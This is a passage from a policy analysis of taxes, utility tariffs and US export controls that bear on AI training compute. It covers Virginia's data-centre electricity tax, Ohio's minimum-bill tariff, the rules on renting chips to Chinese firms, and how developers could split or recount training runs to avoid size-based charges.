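Virginia therefore still gives data centres about three times as much as the new tax collects from them. An operator that buys $1 billion of servers saves $53 million in sales tax, which is more than a 500-megawatt site owes in a year under the new tax. The state recovers some of the money from the business that the tax break attracts. A legislative commission estimated that each dollar companies saved between fiscal 2021 and 2025 brought in 22 cents of state tax, not counting local taxes, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). The commission's 2024 estimate was 48 cents.

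### What it adds to a training run

A 500-megawatt site running all year owes

500,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.011 = $48.2 million.

A training run that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days uses 216 million kilowatt-hours, and the tax is $2.4 million. If the developer rents the chips for $300 million, the tax adds 0.8 percent. This estimate may be too high, because 100 megawatts can power about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which makes $300 million only $2.90 per chip-hour. At the on-demand price of $5.45 used earlier, the rental would cost $565 million and the tax would add 0.4 percent.

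In the earlier example, where every doubling of a run is worth the same to the developer, a 0.8 percent price increase shrinks the run by 0.8 percent. The largest runs are growing fivefold a year, so developers would make up the difference in less than two days. To double the cost of the $300 million run, Virginia would have to charge $1.39 per kilowatt-hour, 126 times the current rate.

A developer that rents chips might not pay even this much. The cloud company or landlord usually holds the electricity account, and whether it can pass on the tax depends on the contract. Wingfield therefore advises operators to check their leases and long-term agreements.

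### The refund above $600 million

Virginia keeps at most $600 million a year from the tax. It puts anything above that into a separate fund, deducts the cost of running the tax and refunds the rest in the following fiscal year, without interest. Each operator's refund depends on its share of the tax collected in the year that produced the excess.

This changes what operators pay for additional electricity. If all data centres together use X kilowatt-hours and one operator uses x of them, that operator first pays 0.011x dollars. Ignoring administrative costs, the state refunds a total of 0.011X − 600 million, of which the operator receives the fraction x/X. Its final bill is

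0.011x − (0.011X − 600 million) × x/X = 600 million × x/X.

One more kilowatt-hour raises both x and X, so the marginal rate is the derivative of this bill with everyone else's use held constant:

(600 million ÷ X) × (1 − x/X).

The rate falls as the operator's share rises. The ceiling takes effect at 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours, equivalent to 6.2 gigawatts running all year. At 60 billion kilowatt-hours, the rates are:

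| Operator's share of all use | Average rate after refund | Marginal rate after refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 cents | 0.99 cents |
| 10% | 1.00 cents | 0.90 cents |
| 30% | 1.00 cents | 0.70 cents |
| 50% | 1.00 cents | 0.50 cents |

Below the ceiling, every operator pays 1.1 cents on each additional kilowatt-hour. Above it, an operator with a 30 percent share pays 0.7 cents, because using more electricity also increases its share of the refund. The tax on its 100-megawatt training run falls from $2.4 million to about $1.5 million. The state's total revenue doesn't change, so the $1.5 million this operator pays for the run reduces the other operators' combined bill by the same amount. A graduated charge would instead raise the rate for operators that use more electricity.

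National Law Review concludes that Virginia wanted to balance its budget rather than discourage data centres, citing the refund and the two-year limit. States don't usually refund taxes meant to discourage buying, such as those on cigarettes and alcohol, when people buy too much.

### First collections and reactions

The first collection, covering two months, brought in $25 million. Officials expected this to rise to $90 million or more once utilities with older payment systems had caught up, according to WVTF's *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (2026). Schmidt's *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October* (2026) reports that October brought in another $66.5 million, for a total of $91.4 million in the first four months of the fiscal year.

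It is too early to tell whether collections will reach the ceiling. If October's amount is typical, the year's total will be about $623 million and operators will get back $23 million. But October may include late payments for the summer. If collections average $45 million a month, as the officials' estimate for the first two months suggests, the total will be $540 million and operators will get no refund.

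Some of the revenue from Virginia's tax on data centre electricity helps lower health insurance rates for 200,000 Virginians. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that this could give the state a reason to want more data centres. That incentive is limited because Virginia keeps no extra revenue from the tax once use passes 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours.

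The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said the tax would drive away investment. Environmental groups thought lawmakers had done too little about the industry's use of energy and water, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). Lawmakers were still divided when they met in October to discuss the equipment exemption. Senator Creigh Deeds said that most voters wanted at least a moratorium on data centres, but that the industry made up more than 90 percent of economic investment in the state. He was looking for a compromise but wasn't sure one existed, according to WVTF's *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting* (2026). A legislative panel was due to make recommendations by 15 December.

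### Senator Warren's proposal

In *Warren for TIME*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) calls for a national tax on the energy data centres use. This "reasonable excise tax" would focus on companies able to afford it and grow with AI's impact: "the bigger the data center, the more they pay."

This could describe either a flat or a graduated tax. Under a flat rate like Virginia's, a 500-megawatt site already pays ten times as much as a 50-megawatt site. Under a graduated rate, it would also pay more per kilowatt-hour. Suppose the government charged 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on a site's first 100 megawatts of constant use and 2 cents on the rest. A 500-megawatt site would then owe $78.8 million a year, or an average of 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while five separate 100-megawatt sites would owe $43.8 million in total. Warren doesn't say which tax she means. If she means the graduated one, she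 would also need to decide whether to count a company's sites together.

Warren also gives no tax rate, minimum size or definition of a data centre. She doesn't say whether the owner, the operator or the tenant would pay, or how the tax would treat power generated on site and facilities that do little AI work. Broadband Breakfast's *Elizabeth Warren* (2026) guessed that she had in mind a charge "on a per-kilowatt basis". Taken literally, that would tax a site's power capacity, measured in kilowatts, rather than the energy it uses, measured in kilowatt-hours.

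Senator Ron Wyden's proposed tax on data-centre receipts shows how much detail a workable law needs. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would tax whoever runs the site and can sell its services. It would exempt small company IT departments, and small local operators unless they sell to the largest cloud companies. It would set a minimum taxable amount for the largest operators, such as those with more than $25 billion in data-centre assets. This minimum would be the sum of yearly expenses, such as wages and electricity, and part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, with a profit margin added to the total. An operator whose actual receipts were lower than the minimum would pay tax on the minimum instead.

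That rule would cover companies that train on their own chips. An electricity tax also covers them, without having to treat their own use of the chips as a sale, because their data centres use power whether or not anyone rents them.

### Ohio's minimum bill

Faivre and Cen point out that taxing electricity use encourages companies to use less, whereas taxing reserved capacity encourages them to make their demand steadier and more predictable. Ohio has addressed unsteady, unpredictable demand with a tariff, which here means a utility's approved terms and prices.

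The utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio in March 2023. It later reported requests for more than 30,000 megawatts at over 90 sites, although data centres in the area used only about 600 megawatts in 2024, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*. If AEP Ohio built power lines for projects that never opened, its other customers might have to pay for them. In July 2025 the state regulator therefore approved a tariff for new data centres above 25 megawatts. These data centres must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including four years in which a site can build up its use. They must also pay fees if they leave early. Existing data centres are exempt unless they expand by more than 25 megawatts.

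The minimum applies to the demand charge, the part of the bill that depends on a site's peak power draw. According to the law firm Vorys, the previous minimum was 65 percent, and the new one depends on the size of the data centre, up to 85 percent. Customers pay separately for the energy they use.

A minimum bill can make it cheaper for a company to use capacity it has already contracted for. For example, a data centre might have a contract for 100 megawatts but be using 60, with a demand charge of $10 per kilowatt per month and an energy price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its operator is considering a training run that would use another 25 megawatts around the clock.

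| Extra cost per month | No minimum bill | 85% minimum bill |
|---|---|---|
| Demand charge | $250,000 | none |
| Energy | $912,500 | $912,500 |
| Total | $1,162,500 | $912,500 |
| Per kilowatt-hour | 6.4 cents | 5.0 cents |

With the minimum bill, the operator already pays for 85 megawatts, so the run adds nothing to its demand charge and the marginal cost of electricity falls by more than a fifth. This makes the run cheaper, but the saving is only about 3 cents per GB300-hour, too little to affect most decisions about training.

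A second rule can have the opposite effect. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* also sets the minimum at 85 percent of the customer's highest billing demand in the previous 11 months, if this is more than the percentage of contracted capacity. Suppose a smaller data centre has a contract for 100 megawatts with a 60 percent minimum, and normally uses 60 megawatts. A training run raises its demand to 90 megawatts for three months, which adds $900,000 to its demand charges. For the next 11 months the site must pay for 76.5 megawatts, which costs another $1.8 million. For this site, a short, intense run costs more than one that spreads the same computation over a longer period.

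The tariff raises the cost of committing to a new site. At the assumed price, 12 years of minimum charges on a 100-megawatt contract come to $122 million, ignoring the lower charges in the first years. The customer must provide collateral for half of this, $61 million, unless it has strong credit ratings and more than ten times that amount in cash. Google could meet these conditions much more easily than a startup. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta nevertheless opposed the tariff and proposed an alternative that would have shifted more of the cost to households, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026).

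AEP Ohio says speculative projects dropped out once it asked for financial commitments, but critics are not convinced (The Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026). Some of those projects may never have been serious, so their withdrawal doesn't show that the tariff reduced how much compute anyone built.

Virginia will soon combine the two approaches. From January 2027, its large customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for and 60 percent of the generation capacity, according to American Action Forum's *Virginia's New Data Center Electricity Rate Class*. A site below its minimum would still pay the electricity tax on each additional kilowatt-hour, but it might avoid a similar amount in demand charges because it already owes the minimum. In the Ohio example, the demand charge comes to 1.4 cents per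 kilowatt-hour at constant use, slightly more than Virginia's 1.1-cent tax. A utility regulator's minimum charges could therefore cancel out an electricity tax meant to discourage training.

### Site size and run size

Taxing electricity is attractive because utilities already meter it. Some governments have ended discounts for data centres instead of creating a new tax. Sweden and Norway no longer tax data centres' electricity at a reduced rate, and Finland planned to end its own reduced rate in July 2026, according to the Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry.

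But the same amount of electricity can produce different amounts of computation, depending on the chip. At the speed Nvidia reported, 10^26 FLOP on GB300 chips takes about 55 million kilowatt-hours, on which Virginia's tax is $600,000. If an H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the same run on H100s takes 97 million kilowatt-hours and the tax is $1.1 million. Each new generation of chips therefore lowers the tax per FLOP, so owners of older chips pay more for the same training run.

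Most rules for large data centres apply to sites above a set power capacity. The table shows how much training a site at each threshold could do in 90 days if it used only GB300s. Texas and Georgia have rules similar to Ohio's. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* reports that a federal bill, which has passed the Senate but not the House, would make larger sites pay more of the cost of expanding the grid.

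| Rule | Threshold | Possible training in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's electricity tax | 1 MW | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Federal grid-cost bill | 20 MW | 8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| AEP Ohio's tariff | 25 MW | 10^26 FLOP |
| Texas grid law | 75 MW | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Georgia Power's rules | 100 MW | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |

A site can exceed these figures by running for longer. A developer could repeat Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with 126 megawatts in 90 days or with 31 megawatts in a year. The developer would pay the same flat electricity tax either way, since both runs use the same amount of energy. If the tax rate rose with the size of the site, the developer could pay less for the slower run.

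A large site may do no training at all. Under the graduated rates in the example above, a 500-megawatt data centre that only answers customers' requests would pay 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while a smaller, 126-megawatt site repeating Grok 4's training run would pay 1.2 cents. Many sites also serve several companies at once, and the electricity meter can't show which of them is training a model.

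Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. It covers any facility used for large-scale AI model development and any facility above 20 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The first criterion could include a small site that trains for a long time, but the 20-megawatt threshold would still include large sites that do no training. To charge only for large training runs, a government would need developers' records of what their chips were doing. With those records, it could charge for the computation directly instead of the electricity.

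## American export limits on chips and rented computing power

The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export rules that already require companies to count computing power and find out who rents it. The rules are meant to hold back foreign rivals, not large training runs as such, but they are the closest existing example of a limit on rented compute.

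BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its rated peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 is rated at about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. For a group of chips, BIS adds up their TPPs and calls the total "aggregate TPP".

### The AI Diffusion Rule

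In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), soon known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the trained parameters of some closed models. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), compared the rule to the Allied powers' rationing systems in the First World War.

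The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies had almost unrestricted access to chips. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes had no access. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each had a cap on the total TPP they could import.

A customer in a middle-tier country could buy chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and these small orders didn't count towards the country's cap. Larger orders did, unless the buyer had an authorisation from BIS. A "national" authorisation gave a company its own allowance in a given country, which by the end of 2027 would have been more than six times the cap for everyone else there. A "universal" authorisation, for companies based in the top tier, let them build data centres abroad without separate licences. In return,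 they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI compute in top-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of it in the United States.

The table converts these quantities to H100s and shows how long the chips would take to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.

| Limit in the AI Diffusion Rule | TPP | H100s | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
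|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 58 days |
| National authorisation, end of 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 9 days |

A developer that obtained a whole country's cap could have repeated Grok 4's training run in about 290 days. Hughes Hubbard & Reed expected companies without an authorisation to race for the quota. The chips would then have gone to whoever applied first, even if another company valued them more and would have outbid the first applicant in an auction.

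The AI Diffusion Rule's provisions were never tested. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of them, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which says that it "has never been enforced".

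### Renting chips that companies could not buy

Older controls stayed in force throughout. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to another country, according to Mondaq. But the 2023 rule didn't address whether renting out the chips' computing power also required a licence. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology.

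A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s in Malaysia could apparently rent them there. A local or foreign company imported the chips, put them in a data centre and sold time on them over the internet. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that TikTok's owner ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

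Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips were probably smuggled to China, but the article suggests there was little reason to smuggle them when renting them out seemed to be legal.

Haslam (2026) reports in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* that Nvidia told data centres, apparently as a rule of thumb, that 51 percent of their business had to come from companies that weren't Chinese. Under that rule, Chinese customers could still use 49,000 of the chips in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in 59 days.

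### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based data-centre company, became the best-known example. It supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). According to Singapore corporate records, its assets grew about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. If all that revenue came from renting out H100s at $2 an hour, about 16,800 chips would have run all year, performing roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

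Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips into China, which would have broken the export rules regardless of how they treated renting. The company said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of this. Singapore is investigating, and Megaspeed says it is cooperating with BIS and has hired an American law firm to take a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*. Megaspeed is also suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies, as McQue (2026) describes in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. Whether that was illegal depends on how one reads the 2023 rule. Neither the American nor the Singaporean government has publicly found that Megaspeed broke the law.

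The case also drew attention to Nvidia, whose chief executive resigned in November 2026 amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. BIS released its new rule a few days later.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives or will give such companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, equivalent to 758 H100s or four of Nvidia's GB300 racks. BIS decides each application individually.

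"Knowing" about a forbidden use includes being aware that it is highly probable. Suppliers therefore have to ask data centres how they check their customers, and whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If a data centre refuses to answer, or can't, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when someone else rents the chips to train models for a company from a listed country.

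The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre takes on a Chinese customer and passes the threshold two years after its chips were imported, its owner or operator has to get a licence, even if another company imported the chips. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue.

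An exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content. ByteDance could use it to rent chips for choosing which videos TikTok shows. The data centre must use the computing power only for the recommender system, so chips that also train a language model at night would not qualify. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system may not generate new content.

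The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who uses them. American-owned companies are exempt if their suppliers report the quantity, TPP and destination of the chips to BIS each month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a similar licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

### How small a training run the limit affects

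To keep the arithmetic simple, take 750 H100s at 40 percent utilisation:

- 750 × (4 × 10^14) = 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second
- 10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 386 days
- 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or 10.6 years

With 750 H100s, the most the limit allows, Grok 4's training run would take 53 years. To finish it in 90 days, a developer would need 161,000 H100s, more than 200 times the limit. The limit therefore affects runs far smaller than the largest ones. At $2 per chip-hour, 750 H100s cost only $13 million a year.

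A patient developer could still train a useful model. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 37 billion parameters for each one, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. That would take about four months on 750 H100s, though the experiments needed to develop such a model also take a lot of compute.

The limit makes additional compute extremely valuable to a company that depends on renting. In the earlier examples, each doubling of a run is worth $1 billion to the developer. If such a developer has only 750 H100s for a year, it can perform 0.095 × 10^26 FLOP. Additional compute is then worth $1,443 million ÷ 0.095, or about $15 billion, per 10^26 FLOP at the margin, which is over 100 times the market price. The real shadow price is surely lower, since Chinese developers also have domestic chips and older American ones, and a small first model may be worth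 less than the formula implies. Even a fraction of that value would pay for extensive efforts to hide a customer's identity.

### What the threshold counts

TPP measures speed, while the size of a training run is a quantity of computation, so a limit in TPP doesn't account for how long anyone uses the chips. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds the limit, although it can perform only 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. A company that keeps 700 of them for a year stays under the limit and can perform 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 36 times as much. A charge based on the size of a run would have to combine BIS's count of chips with hours of use.

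TPP is also based on the manufacturer's claimed peak performance, which poorly predicts how training speed differs between generations of chips. Nvidia's B300, the chip in its GB300 systems, has a TPP of about 54,000, or 3.4 times that of an H100. But at the speed Nvidia reported for its GB300 training run, each chip did only about 2.7 times the useful work assumed here for an H100. A developer who stays under the limit with 222 B300s can therefore do about a fifth less training than one with 750 H100s.

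Adding up the chips is harder than rating them. BIS counts across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this includes sites with only a digital connection, such as those that balance workloads or copy data between them. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s in each of ten data centres and trained one model on all of them together, the sites would presumably count as linked, with a total of 111 million TPP. If each site did unrelated work, the company could stay under the limit at every one. Counting linked sites together is a sensible way to find large training runs, because chips working on the same model have to exchange data constantly. But a cloud company sees only the chips it rents out, and may not know that its customer has rented more elsewhere.

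It is less clear how the threshold treats several customers in one data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access that "companies" in listed countries receive there, while Katten describes the threshold as more than 12 million TPP for "a" company. Suppose three unrelated Chinese startups each rent 300 H100s from the same provider. Together they exceed the limit, so the provider needs a licence if BIS adds up their use, but not if it counts each startup separately. A graduated charge would raise the same question, but the answer is easier, because the charge should combine the use of affiliates and partners who work on one run and count unrelated customers separately.

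The ownership checks are probably the most useful precedent for such a charge. BIS requires them partly to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", and a developer could similarly try to split its bill between subsidiaries. Governments abroad have also begun to collect relevant information. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

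But these checks mostly establish who the customer is, not how the chips are used. That is enough for BIS because, apart from the recommender exemption, it doesn't distinguish between uses. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to answer customers' questions falls under the same limit as one that trains a model on them.

### American developers and their costs

The rule does not restrict the largest American training runs. As National Law Review points out, it does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 2,300 times the threshold, and OpenAI needs no licence under this rule to use all of it for one run. The rule also does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Texas.

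The rule may make large runs elsewhere slightly cheaper. If Chinese companies have to give up their rented chips in Southeast Asia, the owners will look for other customers. Suppose companies from listed countries lost access to the 5 percent of all rented compute they were using, and the number of chips stayed fixed. If the remaining customers spend the same amount as before, as in the chip-cap example, the price falls by 5 percent. An H100 contract at $2.35 an hour would then cost $2.23, and the developer that would have trained at 10.4 × 10^26 FLOP would choose 10.9 × 10^26. Over time, data-centre owners would build less in response to the lower price.

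If American developers are treated as the leaders and Chinese developers as the followers, the rule resembles a charge on the follower in the race models. Doubling the follower's price made the race slightly safer in Jensen and colleagues' worked example, but that result depends on the assumed parameters, so it is hardly evidence for this rule. BIS justifies the rule by citing military and intelligence risks and does not claim that it makes American development safer.

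### The dispute over legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. But a customer in Beijing can log in to a server in Malaysia without any chip being moved. The law firm WilmerHale says the new rule makes a significant exception to BIS's earlier advice on cloud services.

BIS also seemed to think it needed a new law. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. A company that challenges the rule in court could argue that BIS has taken a power it asked Congress for and did not get.

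BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". It restricts the chips rather than the service by requiring suppliers to get a licence to send hardware to a data centre with a forbidden use. That part looks fairly secure, because export rules have long depended on what the buyer will do with the goods. BIS's claim to control chips that are already installed is more doubtful, because it treats a change to a forbidden use as a transfer within the country, even if the chips stay in the same rack under the same owner. WilmerHale adds that the rule requires existing data centres to get a licence within 90 days without specifying which prohibition the licence would lift.

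BIS now says that the 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's compute remotely, and that companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". National Law Review is openly sarcastic about the idea that the prohibition had been there all along. Data centre operators that relied on the earlier advice might reasonably doubt it too, though those that kept Chinese customers below half of their compute would be in a better position.

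The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

### Selling H200s to China at a price and within a quota

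While BIS was working towards stricter limits on renting, the administration loosened the limits on some sales. Until January 2026, BIS generally refused licences for H200s going to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, and AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, is just under the limit. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, is well above it.

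The policy caps shipments of a product to China at half the shipments of that product to American customers. The chips must also be tested in the United States, and buyers must screen for unauthorised remote access. President Trump said in December 2025 that the government would take 25 percent of the sales. In January 2026 he put a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, with an exemption for chips used in American data centres. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, so H200s bound for China incur the tariff when they enter the United States for testing.

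Demand determines which of the two matters. Suppose Nvidia sells 400,000 H200s to American customers, so it may sell up to 200,000 to China, and Chinese buyers have a fixed amount to spend. The normal price is $30,000 each.

| Chinese budget | Chips without limits | Quota only | Quota and 25% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.5bn | 150,000 at $30,000 | 150,000 at $30,000 | 120,000 at $37,500 |
| $9bn | 300,000 at $30,000 | 200,000 at $45,000 | 200,000 at $45,000 |

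With the smaller budget, the quota has no effect and the tariff reduces sales by a fifth. With the larger one, the quota has already raised the price to $45,000, and the tariff changes neither the price nor the number of chips. The tariff moves $9,000 per chip, or $1.8 billion in total, from Nvidia to the government. Nvidia still receives $36,000 per chip, more than the normal price. A government that sets a quota can therefore use a tax to collect part of the scarcity profit that the seller would otherwise keep.

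Because the quota is tied to American sales, Nvidia can sell one more H200 to China for every two it sells in the United States. When Chinese demand is high, this gives Nvidia a reason to sell H200s cheaply to American customers. The quota also shrinks as those customers move to newer chips, regardless of any change in the security risk.

The H200 quota is also much more generous than the rental limit. A Chinese developer with licences for 20,000 of the 200,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 145 days on its own cluster. It would need a separate licence to rent more than 757 of the same chips from a data centre abroad. If BIS approves purchases and refuses rentals, Chinese companies will have more reason to own chips at home, where the United States can see much less of what they do with them.

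The tariff is also indirect for legal reasons. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge for licence applications. BIS therefore could not auction licences for compute abroad, even if economists might consider that efficient. An import tariff on chips that pass through the country formally avoids both prohibitions, though a court might consider the charge's actual effect.

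## How firms could avoid the charges and limits

The export rules give restricted companies a reason to divide their computing among several sellers. A charge that rises with the size of the training run would give developers the same reason, though some ways to avoid the charge require only one seller.

### One run recorded as four

Suppose a developer plans a project of 10^27 FLOP, and the government puts a 100 percent surcharge on compute above 5 × 10^26 FLOP per run. At $139 million per 10^26 FLOP, the compute costs $1.39 billion and the surcharge adds $694 million.

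During training, software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's parameters and everything else needed to resume. The developer could stop at 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, save a checkpoint, record the run as finished and start a "new" run from there. After four stages, it has the same model that one continuous run would have produced on the same chips from the same data. Each recorded run is half the threshold, so the developer owes nothing.

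Staging costs very little. On 161,000 H100s at $2 an hour each, the whole project takes 180 days, and losing a full day at each of the three breaks would cost about $23 million. Staging also avoids a notch or a quota that applies to each run. It has no effect on a flat tax, or on permits that cover every unit of compute, because the four stages together use as much compute as a single run.

A tax office couldn't treat every restart as evasion, because developers train in stages for ordinary reasons. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, says developers could be moving towards continuous training, in which compute accumulates over long periods without a clear start or end. It also reports that DeepSeek used about 20 percent of R1's compute for training after pretraining.

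### Counting all the compute behind a model

The government could instead charge for all the compute behind the final model. The four stages would then total 10^27 FLOP, and the developer would owe the full $694 million. If it paid after each stage, it would owe nothing for the first two and $347 million for each of the last two.

This rule would also charge some developers far too much. Suppose a developer trains a general model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP and then uses 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP to make each of five specialised versions. In total, this takes 10.5 × 10^26 FLOP and costs $1.46 billion.

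| Method | Surcharge on the general model | Surcharge on each version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version pays for everything behind it | $417m | $486m | $2.85bn |
| Each version pays only for new compute | $417m | $69m | $764m |

Crediting the developer for compute it has already declared removes the double counting. The developer still pays the top rate on small adaptations, although it would pay nothing on a separate run of the same size. Under the same rule, a developer that adds 10^26 FLOP a year to one model starts to pay the surcharge in the sixth year, though it has never done a large run and 5 × 10^26 FLOP may be ordinary by then.

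Letting old compute drop out of the count after two years would fix that. A developer could exploit this by spacing its four stages 13 months apart, so that no more than two ever counted at once. But the last stage would then start more than three years after the first. If the largest runs grew fivefold each year, they would be nearly 190 times as large by then.

### Two sets of accounting rules

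Casper and colleagues propose seven rules for counting compute and cost. Besides exempting safety work, the rules would let developers leave out free resources that others have released openly, and estimate what they can't measure, such as the compute used to generate answers they bought from another company's model. Developers would file itemised reports for auditors. Regulators would set separate thresholds for compute and cost, and update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly, for example every three or six months.

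Separate thresholds for spending and compute make it harder for a developer to stay below both. A developer that pays people to write training data spends a lot of money but uses no compute. Generating the data with a model instead uses a lot of compute and little money.

Under these rules, companies that formally agree to build a model together count as one developer, so they can't each claim part of the training. Open resources are exempt, but regulators could make a developer count anything it had released itself within about six months before the new project. Our developer could still train to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, release the model openly, wait seven months and continue training. This would save it $694 million but give competitors a model that cost just as much to train.

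*Training Compute Thresholds* counts less. It includes computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, or that creates training material specific to that model's current state. The two approaches agree about the four stages but differ on much else:

| Compute used for | Casper and colleagues | *Training Compute Thresholds* |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stages of the same model | count | count |
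| Discarded attempts | count | leave out |
| Synthetic data that other models could use | count | leave out |
| A teacher model whose outputs train the new one | count its training | count only running it |
| Training that only makes the model safer | leave out | count |

A project might use 5 × 10^26 FLOP for ordinary training, 10^26 for safety training, 2 × 10^26 for discarded attempts and 2 × 10^26 for synthetic data generation. Casper and colleagues' rules leave out only the safety training, so they count 9 × 10^26 FLOP and the surcharge is $556 million. The Joint Research Centre study's approach leaves out the discarded attempts and the synthetic data, so it counts 6 × 10^26 FLOP and the surcharge is $139 million. The study accepts that its treatment of synthetic data is open to dispute, because the introductory text of the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities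 to count.

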